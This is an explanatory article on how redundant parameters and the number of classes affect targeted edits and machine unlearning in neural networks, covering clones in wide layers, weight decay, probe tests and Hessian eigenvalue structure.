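# How redundant parameters and the number of classes affect targeted edits to neural networks

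## Redundancy, targeted edits, and how their cost and side effects are measured

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which are set from examples during training. Large networks usually have many more parameters than their task needs. A network is redundant to the extent that fewer units or parameters could compute the same function. Redundancy affects targeted edits, which aim to change one thing about a trained network and keep the rest as it was. For example, the operator of a face-recognition service may have to remove one person on request, or the developer of a language model may want to correct one wrong fact. Training a large model from scratch for every such request is too expensive, and editing the trained network is cheaper. How big the edit has to be, and what else it damages, depends in part on how much spare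 capacity the network has and where that capacity is.

### From an image to a set of scores

Much of the research on such edits uses image classifiers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, can be written as a list of 3,072 numbers. The simplest classifier in Stanford CS231n (2025), a university lecture course, multiplies that list by a table of weights with 10 rows and 3,072 columns, which gives one score for each of 10 classes. It then adds a separate fixed number, called a bias, to each score and predicts the class with the highest score.

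Deep networks put layers of units between the image and this last multiplication. A unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. In a convolutional layer, the standard kind for images, a unit means one channel: a small filter that slides across the image and produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The outputs of the last layer before the scores are the network's features. In the notation of Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, the score of class k for an image x is

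w_k · φ(x) + b_k

where φ(x) is the list of features, w_k the weights that connect them to class k, and b_k the bias. Each unit therefore contributes its activity times one weight, and the score is the sum of these contributions plus the bias. The gap between the score of the correct class and that of its strongest rival is the margin.

Training lowers a network's loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the right answers. A network is over-parameterised when it has enough parameters to fit its training data with zero or almost zero error. Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, set the threshold at a training error of 0.1% and moved networks across it by changing their width, the number of units per layer. Very wide networks generally do as well as narrow ones or better on new images, even though they could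 memorise the training images.

### Three meanings of redundancy

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix et al., 2019) distinguishes two properties a surplus unit can have. A unit is prunable if switching it off hardly changes the network's output. It is linearly redundant if its activity is always a weighted sum of the activities of other units in its layer. To measure prunability, Casper and colleagues switched off random sets of units and estimated how many they could switch off before 20% of the predicted labels changed. To measure linear redundancy, they counted the independent patterns of activity that account for 95% of the variation in a layer, and treated any units beyond that number as redundant.

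Casper and colleagues proved by construction that redundancy and prunability need not occur together. Their construction doubles the size of a layer just before the output without changing what the network computes. If the new units have outgoing weights of zero, they are prunable. They are also redundant if they exactly copy the old units, but not if they respond to something unrelated. If the new units are copies and the large outgoing weights in each pair largely cancel, every unit has a duplicate but none can be removed safely. For example, a unit with activity 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 could be given a weight of 50.5, and its copy a weight of −49.5. Their contributions still sum to 1, but removing the copy raises the output to 50.5.

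Redundancy in a third sense concerns parameters, whether or not they correspond to whole units. A direction is a change to many weights at once in fixed proportions. The loss rises sharply along stiff directions and hardly changes along flat ones. Linear redundancy automatically produces flat directions. For example, if two identical units both have outgoing weights of 1, changing those weights to 1 + t and 1 − t leaves the output the same for any t. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports that redundant units produced flat directions in this way in networks with one hidden layer, and that larger networks had more of them.

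A network can have redundancy that cannot be exploited by removing individual weights or units, which matters for editing. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained small "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" network of known width, then counted how many directions in parameter space they had to keep to recover the student's performance. Each added unit required 10.8 more directions while the student was narrower than the teacher, but only 1.7 beyond the teacher's width, although every unit still added 21 parameters. However, the number of parameters that three standard pruning methods had to keep continued to rise, because the spare capacity lay in combinations of parameters across the whole network. The experiments were small, and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the number of necessary directions kept growing with width. Even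 so, the results suggest that a parameter count is an unreliable measure of redundancy.

### Targeted edits and unlearning

A targeted edit changes chosen parameters or units and is meant to alter one behaviour without affecting the others. The bluntest form, ablation, sets a unit's output, or the weights feeding it, to zero or to a neutral value. In *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ablated the units in a single layer that were most relevant to one class. A gentler form shrinks weights. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) scaled down weights that were much more important for the target's data than for the training data as a whole, and shrank them more when the ratio between the two importances was larger.

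In other edits, training determines which weights change. One common method gives the target's images random wrong labels and trains for a few more rounds. Another trains the network to increase its loss on those images. Language models can also be edited to change a stored fact. After such an edit, the model should complete a sentence about where a company has its headquarters with a different city, and complete sentences about other companies as before.

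Many of these edits are forms of machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. The data to remove form the forget set, and the rest of the training data form the retain set. The forget set may be a whole class, part of a class, or scattered individual examples. Researchers compare the edited model with a new one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Because that retraining is slow, they look for edits that approximate the new model's behavior with less compute.

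Over-parameterisation makes that aim harder to state. When a model is too small to fit everything, one can define success as the lowest possible loss on the retain set. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, observe that an over-parameterised model already meets this definition before any editing, because it fits the retain set. They also prove that when a model fits all its training data exactly, gradient-based methods only add noise, because the gradient of the loss is zero on both the forget set and the retain set. They instead aim for the simplest model that fits the retain set. Retrained models also differ from each other by chance, so Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten and tested whether an edited model fell outside the range of variation among them.

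### A score spread over units

A made-up example shows why redundancy should affect how many units an edit has to zero. Suppose 20 units each contribute 0.5 to the correct class's score for one image, for a total of 10, and the strongest rival class scores 6. Zeroing m of these units lowers the correct class's score to 10 − 0.5m, so the two classes tie after 8 units are zeroed and the prediction changes after the ninth. If 5 units contribute 2 each instead, the score before the edit is still 10, but the classes tie after 2 units are zeroed and the prediction changes after the third.

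In general, if n units share a score S equally and the margin is M, the network keeps predicting the class until more than nM/S of them are removed. This limit depends as much on the margin as on the number of units sharing the score. With the rival at 8 instead of 6, the limits drop from 8 and 2 to 4 and 1. A small edit may therefore succeed because few units support the class or because a rival class scored almost as high, and the number of cuts alone is not enough to determine which.

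The edit becomes larger and more damaging if the units serve both classes. Suppose each of the 20 units also contributes 0.2 to the rival class's score, with the remaining 2 points coming from elsewhere. Each cut now narrows the gap by only 0.3, so the prediction changes at the fourteenth cut. By then the rival's score has fallen from 6 to 3.2, which could cause the network to misclassify some of that class's own images.

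The number of cuts needed also depends on whether the units are targeted or chosen at random. Suppose the 20 units sit in a layer of 100 whose other units contribute nothing to either class. Random cuts then take about 43 tries on average to hit nine of the 20. If the score is concentrated in 5 units, they take about 50 to hit three. Concentrating the score therefore means a targeted edit needs far fewer cuts, while random damage becomes, if anything, slightly less dangerous. A network's tolerance of random ablation is thus a poor guide to how many well-chosen cuts it would take to remove a class.

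### Measuring cost, side effects and what remains

An edit can be measured by the number of units it changes, the fraction of a layer they make up, or the computing time it takes. Counts and fractions can rank two edits in opposite orders. Chang and colleagues zeroed 80 units to remove a class from a network trained on MNIST, and 400 to remove one from a network trained on mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs with many more classes. The 80 units were about 16% of their layer, and the 400 were about 10% of a larger layer. In the made-up example, 8 of 20 and 2 of 5 are both 40% of the units that carry the class, so only the count or the share of the whole layer distinguishes them.

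Side effects have to be measured separately, because an edit that ruins the whole network also removes the target class. Researchers usually report accuracy on the target alongside accuracy on everything else. In tests by Yong and colleagues, a method called UNSIR reduced target accuracy to 0%, but it also left accuracy on the remaining classes at 27.55%, compared with 98.74% for a retrained model. Gao and colleagues applied UNSIR to one class of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept 91.84% accuracy on the rest. Side effects can therefore depend on the settings of a particular run as well as on the method.

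Accuracy on the remaining classes is also an average, so damage to a single class lowers it less when there are more classes. Suppose every class has the same number of test images and near-perfect accuracy before an edit, and the edit reduces accuracy to zero on one neighbouring class as well as its target. In a ten-class model, the average over the nine remaining classes falls by about 11 points. In a 100-class model it falls by about 1 point, which is easy to dismiss as noise. Comparisons between models with few and many classes therefore need figures for individual classes to rule out such damage.

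Even when both accuracies look as intended, an edit may have removed very little. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) points to the simplest case, in which lowering a class's bias makes the network less likely to predict that class but can leave its features largely intact. In the made-up example, subtracting 5 from the class's score makes the network assign the image to the rival class, even though all 20 units still work.

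A linear probe tests whether an edit has removed a class from a network's features. The experimenter freezes the features, trains a new final layer on labelled images from every class, including the target, and measures accuracy on the target. Gao and colleagues did this after random-label training had cut accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class from 93.98% to 0%, and the new layer classified 92.49% of that class's images correctly. Training only the final layer on the random labels also gave 0% accuracy on the target, with 93.39% on the other classes, even though this left the features unchanged.

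The same probe recognised 77.35% of the class in a model retrained without any images of it. Features that distinguish the other nine classes evidently separate the tenth fairly well too. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, found this effect across 66 combinations of dataset, network and number of removed classes, and it was stronger in more accurate models. In one combination, the probe scored 75.50% on retrained features and 4.61% on features from a network with random weights. The interpretation of a probe result therefore depends on the goal of the edit. If the goal is to remove the influence of the data, the fair comparison is between the edited model's 92.49% and the retrained model's 77.35%, and the edit falls short by about 15 points. If the goal is to make the class unrecognisable from the features, as Cai and colleagues require, the retrained model fails too.

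Other tests need less data or measure something more practical. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) averages the features of a few images from the target class and checks whether the features of new images from that class are close to the average. Yong and colleagues retrained edited models on a small part of the forget set and counted the rounds until target accuracy returned to 90%. The standard test for single examples is a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to try to tell whether an example was in its training data. Alon and Dar treat a success rate of 50%, which is equal to chance, as ideal.

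### Two claims about redundancy

One claim is that redundancy makes something harder to remove from a network but limits the side effects of removing it. The example with 20 and 5 units makes the added difficulty plausible if the redundant units each carry a share of the target's score. Idle units would not make removal harder, and flat directions that mix all the parameters might not either. Side effects are limited only if the remaining classes have enough support from other units to withstand the cuts, so this part of the claim fails where those classes rely on the same units as the target.

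The other claim is that models with more classes respond to smaller edits. Chang and colleagues proposed this after finding that editing a smaller fraction of a layer was enough on their datasets with more classes, and they attributed the difference to lower redundancy. A smaller margin would have the same effect, since each added class is another that could outscore the predicted one. A wider layer would too, if edit size is measured as a percentage of the layer. A proper test would vary the number of classes, keep the architecture and the width of the edited layer fixed, and report the margin along with the number of units cut.

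## Wide networks that store copies of the same features

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found that in some image classifiers, redundant units each seem to carry part of the information about a class. When the last hidden layer was wide enough, almost any random subset of its neurons above a certain size could replace the whole layer. They call such a subset a clone.

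### Keeping some neurons and silencing the rest

In their main experiments, Doimo and colleagues trained a fully connected network to tell whether a handwritten MNIST digit was odd or even. They also trained convolutional networks of a type called Wide-ResNet-28 to classify photographs from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The last hidden layer had 512 neurons for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,024 for CIFAR-100. For each subset size, they drew 500 random subsets of that layer's neurons, set the layer's other neurons to zero and measured the error without retraining any weights.

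The output layer can still classify inputs using a random subset of neurons because removing the rest shrinks every class's score by a similar proportion. Suppose 80% of the neurons are silenced at random, and each class's score depends on many neurons. Each score then falls to about a fifth of its old value, so scores of 10 and 6 become roughly 2 and 1.2, and the same class still ranks first. Mistakes arise when one class happens to lose a larger share of its score than another, which becomes less likely as more neurons are kept.

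Very small subsets of neurons had high test error, but the error fell quickly with each added neuron. Beyond a critical size, the error fell more slowly and approached a floor, which Doimo and colleagues estimated by averaging the predictions of 20 of the widest networks. The gap between a subset's error and this floor shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons kept. Subsets above the critical size also had about the same error as complete networks trained at the same width.

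The square root matters because it is how noise averages out. If n measurements of the same quantity each have independent noise with standard deviation σ, their mean has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so four times as many measurements halve the noise. If any two measurements instead share some of their noise, with correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the mean is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

and it never falls below σ√ρ. A gap that keeps shrinking as one over the square root therefore suggests that the extra neurons are fresh, independently noisy estimates of the same features. Neurons that added new features would lower the error faster, as they did in the small subsets.

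The exponent alone is only suggestive. Averaging reduces squared errors as 1/n rather than 1/√n, and Doimo and colleagues note that Geiger and colleagues earlier found test error falling as one over the width in networks trained without weight decay. Stronger evidence comes from the activity of the neurons.

### Three signs of a clone

Above the critical size, a subset of neurons had close to zero error on the training images. Doimo and colleagues also used linear regression to predict the activity of every neuron in the layer from the neurons in the subset, and the predictions accounted for almost all the variation.

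They then examined the regression's errors. If a subset lacks some feature, the regression will mispredict all the neurons that respond to that feature together, so its errors will be correlated across neurons. The errors were large and correlated below the critical size, but the correlation fell almost to zero above it, as one would expect if only independent noise was left.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of surplus unit, prunable and redundant, and these tests check for both. If a subset of the neurons still classifies the training images without retraining, the silenced neurons were prunable, at least as a group. They were linearly redundant if the subset can reconstruct the layer. A layer made of clones has both properties.

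### How much random damage a layer can absorb

The critical size was about 50 neurons for digit parity, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. Dividing the layer's width by the critical size gives a rough number of copies. Subtracting the critical size from the width gives the number of neurons that one could silence at random while the network still fits the training images. The last two columns below are illustrative calculations from the figures of Doimo and colleagues, and the bottom row is an extrapolation.

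| Task | Final neurons | Critical size | Copies | Removable at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST parity (2 classes) | 512 | 50 | about 10 | about 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 100 | about 5 | about 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 200 | about 5 | about 80% |
| CIFAR-100, narrower network | 512 | 200 (assumed) | about 2.5 | about 61% |

The extrapolation assumes that a network half as wide would still need 200 neurons to represent the 100 classes. This can be partly checked against a CIFAR-100 network with 512 final neurons that Doimo and colleagues also followed through training. They put its clone size at 128 to 256, which would make 50% to 75% of the layer removable, a range that includes the 61%. The critical sizes are approximate in any case. In an appendix, Doimo and colleagues give 64 for CIFAR-10 and 128 for CIFAR-100, which would raise the removable share in the two wide photograph networks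 to about 88%.

Removable neurons still improve test accuracy. Training error begins to rise at the critical size, but test accuracy falls earlier because there are fewer copies to average over. On CIFAR-10, complete networks with 512 final neurons scored 96.1%, and those with 128 scored 95.2%. Subsets above the critical size do about as well as complete networks of the same width, so silencing three quarters of the layer should lower test accuracy by about one percentage point. The same comparison for CIFAR-100, between 1,024 and 256 neurons, gives a loss of just over two points.

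The width of the last layer is also a poor guide to the number of copies. Doimo and colleagues fixed the last layer of a DenseNet, another convolutional design, at 128 neurons and widened everything before it. Clones still formed, and each required only about 16 neurons, compared with about 350 in the same design without the narrow last layer. But widening only the last layer of a narrow network left its test error roughly constant. Copies appear in the last layer only if there is spare capacity throughout the network.

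### Why weight decay and long training matter

Clones appeared in wide networks only under certain conditions. One was weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each training step. When Doimo and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet and a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, the regression errors stayed correlated throughout training, and the test error of subsets no longer followed the square-root law.

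The other condition was that training continued until the training error reached zero. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), a thesis completed in 2022, describes the timing. The full CIFAR-10 network fit its training images after about 160 epochs, or passes through the data. Around that time, random subsets of 64 neurons still got about 4% of the training images wrong. Over the next 20 epochs or so, their error fell to about 0.5%, and subsets of 128 and 256 reached zero. The full network's test error fell from 4.8% to 3.9% in the same period. Two networks that both fit their training data can therefore differ in how complete their copies are, depending on when training stopped.

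Later theory offers a reason for the effect of weight decay. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, analysed networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Weight decay keeps pulling on the weights after the network has fit its data, so the outputs settle slightly away from the right answers. The errors that remain are approximately

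e = −λ(K + λI)⁻¹y

where y is the list of right answers, λ the strength of the weight decay, I the identity matrix, and K a matrix that measures how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. As the weights shrink, so does K, and e grows. These small errors slowly rotate each neuron's incoming weights towards one of a limited number of directions. Neurons that reach the same direction have proportional activity and act as one neuron. If λ is zero, the errors vanish once the network fits its data exactly, and nothing rotates the neurons any further.

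In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained 200 neurons on four data points. The network reached its lowest training loss at epoch 447, when its neurons still pointed in many directions. By epoch 80,000, the surviving neurons had formed tight groups. The analysis covers a much simpler network than a Wide-ResNet, but Xu and colleagues also saw weights align under weight decay in a Transformer, the design behind most language models.

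Copies may also arise in other ways. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) points out that all neurons in a layer follow the same equation during training. If that equation has fewer stable end points than the layer has neurons, many neurons will end up at the same one. Small starting weights and dropout, which turns off random units during training, also make this grouping more likely.

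### No clones on ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, gave a different result. Doimo and colleagues trained ResNet-50 convolutional networks at several widths, up to 8,192 final neurons, four times the standard number. The widest still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and subsets of its final neurons showed none of the signs of clones. Their error fell faster than the square-root law predicts as the subsets grew, the regression errors remained correlated, and 4,096 neurons were not enough to reconstruct the other half of the layer. The researchers concluded that 8,192 neurons were too few to encode all the relevant features more than once.

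Some neurons in an ImageNet network are still dispensable. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, took networks trained on ImageNet, kept random subsets of the last hidden layer and trained a new linear output layer for a different task. With a standard ResNet-50, they could discard 90% of the 2,048 neurons and still reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 they could discard only 50%, and for a set of 102 kinds of flower only 20%. The new output layer could compensate for missing neurons. A layer's redundancy also depends partly on the task, since distinguishing ten broad classes needs only some of what an ImageNet network has learned.

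Nanda and colleagues suggest that the tasks with about 100 classes needed more neurons because they have more classes. The number of classes probably doesn't fully explain this, since a task with 37 breeds of cats and dogs tolerated losing as many neurons as CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes. Pets are common in ImageNet, so features learned from it may suit that task. Width had a clearer effect. When the researchers trained versions of ResNet-50 with fewer final neurons, redundancy decreased, and a version with eight needed almost all of them.

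More recent work has found similar spreading outside these image networks. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Takeshita and colleagues on text embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent passages of text. Deleting up to half of these numbers at random only slightly reduced performance in search and classification. This shows that the information is spread across the numbers, but not that they form independent copies, because accuracy alone would not reveal correlated errors.

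### Surplus units that are not copies

In earlier work from 2019, Casper and colleagues asked more broadly which kinds of surplus unit, prunable or redundant, a network gains as it gets wider. They trained several designs at widths from a quarter of the standard size to four times it, though hardware limits kept them from widening every layer of the largest design. In every network type, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both. Both numbers would be expected only to double in an untrained network, so training makes a larger share of a wide network surplus. The number of units that were not surplus also rose, but more slowly.

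Which kind of redundancy grew with width depended on initialisation, the random weights from which training starts. Casper and colleagues compared common initialisation schemes in AlexNets, an older convolutional design, trained on CIFAR-10. With the smaller starting weights of the Glorot scheme, networks became much more tolerant of random ablation as they widened, but their units became only slightly more correlated. With the larger starting weights of the He scheme, correlations between units rose sharply with width, while tolerance of ablation improved much less. Neither group lost accuracy as it widened. The effect of initialisation was different in small fully connected networks with 10,000 inputs, where the smallest starting weights produced the most redundancy.

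So two networks with the same design and similar accuracy can respond very differently to cuts. Duplicates whose large outgoing weights nearly cancel, as in the earlier example, are one possible reason. In the general form of that example, Casper and colleagues give the two copies outgoing weights of ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b), where θ is the weight the original unit needed and b is any large number. Together they contribute θ times the unit's activity u, whatever b is. Removing the second copy shifts the output by

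½(b − θ)u

which can be made as large as one likes. The information about the feature survives in the remaining copy, but the output layer now receives far too much of it.

Weight decay makes this arrangement unlikely, because its penalty grows with the square of each weight. In the earlier example, the squares of the outgoing weights, 50.5 and −49.5, add up to about 5,000. Two equal weights of 0.5 have the same combined effect, but their squares add up to only 0.5. Harmful duplicates are therefore a greater concern in networks trained without weight decay. The analysis by Xu and colleagues also suggests that this arrangement is unlikely, since neurons with positive and negative outgoing weights were drawn towards different directions and so would not usually become copies of each other.

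Casper and colleagues found redundant units in networks trained on ImageNet, and weight decay only modestly affected how their number grew. Even networks trained on random labels gained redundant units as they widened. These findings are compatible with the conditions for clones, because a layer can have many redundant units without containing two complete copies of anything. For example, if a layer of 8,192 neurons has 5,000 independent patterns of activity, 3,192 neurons are redundant, yet no half of the layer can reconstruct the other half. Clones require much more redundancy than that, as well as an output layer that works with any one copy.

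### Other ways to use extra width

Theory suggests that some wide networks form no copies of the same features. In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) analysed very wide, fully connected networks and found that whether copies formed depended on the function each unit applies to its input. With a sigmoidal function, which levels off at both ends, large groups of neurons responded to the same combinations of classes. With ReLU units, a few neurons carried the class information and the rest responded to the inputs in much the same way whatever the class. In one such network with 500 hidden neurons and three classes, three neurons carried the class information, one per class.

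A network of this second kind would be easy to edit but fragile under random damage. If one neuron among 500 carries a class, an edit only has to remove that neuron, but silencing a random 80% of the layer also removes it four times out of five. Doimo and colleagues' networks, which were trained on photographs, kept working after such damage, so they cannot have stored each class in one neuron, even though Wide-ResNets normally use ReLU units. Their design and training differed from those of van Meegen and Sompolinsky, who used a form of weight decay that depends on the size of the dataset, which they say is uncommon in practice. Xu and colleagues also found groups of many similar neurons in ReLU networks. The type of unit evidently does not determine how a network stores its classes, so an editor would have to check the particular network.

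Standard comparisons of two layers could miss the difference. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky give the example of a two-class network in which each class activates a single neuron, and another in which each class activates half the layer. A common similarity measure, based on how much the activity for one image overlaps with the activity for another, is the same for both networks up to a constant factor.

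Language models may also use their width for superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studies a toy model in which, under strong superposition, the layer represents every feature and the remaining error comes from interference between them. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the loss in that model is inversely proportional to width (an exponent of 1), and a fit to openly available language models gave a similar exponent, 0.91 ± 0.04. The survey cautions that this match does not establish what mechanism operates throughout those models.

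Extra width then improves a network by reducing interference between features, without creating spare copies of them. Silencing one neuron would slightly distort many features, so an edit that zeroes whole neurons would have trouble removing one feature cleanly. The same edit would also have trouble in a network of clones, but there the reason is that many neurons hold copies of the same feature.

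### Reaching every copy

The removable shares in the table apply to random cuts, which leave a fair sample of every feature. A targeted edit could remove a class with far fewer cuts because it does not leave such a sample. Doimo and colleagues did not try to remove a class, so the consequences for editing have to be inferred.

In the earlier example, five units contribute 2 points each and the third cut changes the prediction. If each unit is instead a clone, the edit looks successful once three clones have lost their neurons for the class. But the other two clones still represent the class fully, and a linear probe could find it there. An edit can change the prediction by removing enough copies of the feature to eliminate the margin, but it has to remove all of them to erase the feature.

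The neurons also have no fixed division into five groups, because a clone is any sufficiently large random subset. An editor therefore has to find the relevant neurons one by one from how they respond, and any that the search misses, even a few, may preserve the class. Doimo and colleagues estimated that the activity in the last layer varied along only about 12 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 14 for CIFAR-100. Random subsets needed far more neurons than that to act as clones, but a small set that happened to capture those dimensions might not.

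The critical sizes may also help predict side effects. A clone had about 100 neurons for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and 200 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, or 10 and 2 neurons per class. Each neuron in the CIFAR-100 network therefore probably serves more classes, so removing a class from every copy might take fewer cuts per copy but harm the other classes more.

When Nanda and colleagues randomly dropped neurons from ImageNet networks, the lost accuracy was concentrated in a few classes of the new task. Average accuracy could hide the same kind of uneven damage after an edit.

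## The few sensitive directions in parameter space and their link to the number of classes

Any edit, whether it cuts units, shrinks weights or retrains for a few rounds, is a step in parameter space with a direction and a length. In a network with 10 million parameters, the step δ is a list of the 10 million amounts added to the parameters, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. Steps in most directions barely change the loss. In classifiers, the number of directions that change it sharply is often close to the number of classes.

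### The cost of a small step

For a small step δ, the change in the loss is approximately

ΔL ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss along each parameter, and H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives. The entry h_ij is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j changes. Training drives the slopes towards zero, so at a trained minimum the first term nearly vanishes and only the curvature matters:

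ΔL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

This is easier to read in terms of the Hessian's eigenvectors, a set of perpendicular directions whose contributions to the loss simply add up. The eigenvalue of each direction is the curvature of the loss along it. If an edit moves a distance c_i along the direction with eigenvalue λ_i, then

ΔL ≈ ½ (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …)

Stiff directions have large eigenvalues, and flat directions have eigenvalues near zero. A step of 0.1 along a direction with an eigenvalue of 100 raises the loss by 0.5, while the same step along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 raises it by 0.00005.

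Suppose two of the copied units described earlier have outgoing weights a and b, and the loss is ½(a + b − 1)². All four entries of the Hessian are 1. Raising both weights equally moves along a stiff direction, with an eigenvalue of 2. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, and this direction has an eigenvalue of 0.

Recent theory explains flat directions in larger networks in a similar way. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) traces them to weight changes that would not change the output of a comparable linear network. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, treats a trained network as a small departure from a highly symmetric one whose Hessian has many eigenvalues of exactly zero.

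### Scoring weights one at a time

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), used the second-order estimate to choose which weights to delete. Deleting a weight u_k is a step of −u_k along a single parameter, so its estimated cost is

s_k = ½ h_kk u_k²

This score uses only the diagonal of the Hessian, because the full matrix was too large to compute. Adding the scores of several weights therefore assumes that the damage from deleting them together is the sum of the damage from deleting each alone.

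Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network with 2,578 free parameters, trained to recognize handwritten digits. Deleting the lowest-scoring weights raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve did not fit on the same plot. The summed scores predicted the loss well up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. Beyond that, the actual loss was higher than predicted. They attributed the gap to the neglected off-diagonal entries and to the larger weights they were deleting by then, for which a quadratic estimate is too crude.

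Redundancy makes the diagonal assumption less accurate. Suppose ten identical units each have an outgoing weight of 0.1, with the same kind of loss as before. Each weight scores 0.005, so the predicted increase in loss from deleting all ten is 0.05, but the actual increase is 0.5. The prediction can also be too high. For the earlier pair of copies with outgoing weights of 50.5 and −49.5, the predicted increase from deleting both is about 2,500, but the actual increase is again 0.5. A later paper, *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, criticised the diagonal assumption and proposed Optimal Brain Surgeon.

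### As many large eigenvalues as classes

Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed all the Hessian eigenvalues of small trained networks. Most were near zero, and a few outliers were much larger. To find out what sets the number of outliers, they generated artificial data with 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes, each a Gaussian cluster at a random position in 100-dimensional space. The networks always had two hidden layers of 30 units, so only the output layer grew with the number of classes.

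In the run that Sagun and colleagues highlight, the number of large eigenvalues equaled the number of classes. The results in their appendix match less closely. The table below shows how many eigenvalues in ReLU networks were above a threshold that the researchers chose from the shape of each plot.

| Classes | Trained on all data at once | Trained in small batches | Small batches, wider clusters |
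|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| 20 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| 50 | 49 | 49 | 49 |

The number of outliers clearly rises with the number of classes, but it also depends on the cutoff used to separate outliers from the other eigenvalues. Placing the cutoff at the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues gave 2 outliers in one of the ten-class networks and 4 in one of the 20-class networks. In networks with tanh units, a sigmoidal type, the count by this method barely rose, from 2 outliers for 2, 5 and 10 classes to 3 for 20.

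This is still a better controlled test of class count than a comparison between unrelated datasets, because the hidden layers and the type of data stayed the same. However, every class was a single cluster, so the test cannot separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more clusters.

Making the network wider had no such effect. Sagun and colleagues trained networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units on the same 1,000 MNIST images, and the largest eigenvalues hardly changed. The extra parameters added only flat directions.

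### Where the stiff directions come from

Near the end of training, the Hessian is approximately an average over the training data of terms of the form vvᵀ, where v measures how an example's outputs respond to changes in the parameters. Each term adds curvature only along its own v. If all the images of a class have nearly the same v, their terms add curvature along nearly the same direction, and the average has about as many sensitive directions as there are classes. This average is also called the Fisher information, and some unlearning methods use it to choose which weights to edit.

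*Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2018) confirmed that such class averages account for the outliers in much larger networks. It used three convolutional designs on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and examined the same grouping by class in two ImageNet networks. To test this explanation, *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) computed each image's gradient under every possible wrong label and averaged these gradients by true class. Removing the contribution of the class averages from the Fisher information made the outliers disappear.

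This also explains why researchers often find C − 1 prominent outliers for C classes. If one subtracts the overall average from each of the C class averages, the differences sum to zero, so at most C − 1 of them are independent. The overall average can add one more outlier, which is the largest in Papyan's 2020 account. A group of C(C − 1) smaller eigenvalues lies below these outliers, one for each pairing of a true class with a wrong label. There are 90 of these for ten classes and 9,900 for 100, so the number of moderately stiff directions grows much faster than the number of classes.

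The output layer gives a second reason for C − 1. Adding the same number to every class's score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so only C − 1 differences between scores matter. *Dissecting Hessian* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proved that, in wide two-layer networks with random data and weights, the Hessian with respect to a layer's outputs has approximately C − 1 non-zero eigenvalues. The paper also found that the pattern was often weaker within single layers when networks used batch normalization, a common step that rescales each layer's activity. The sensitive directions may therefore be less distinct for edits confined to one layer in such networks.

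Training moves mostly along the stiff directions. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) measured how much of the gradient lay in the space of the ten stiffest directions while networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The fraction started small but soon rose close to 1. That space also stayed much the same over long periods of training, while the space of the next ten directions kept changing. The space of stiffest directions began to lose stability when it included more than nine directions, one fewer than the number of classes.

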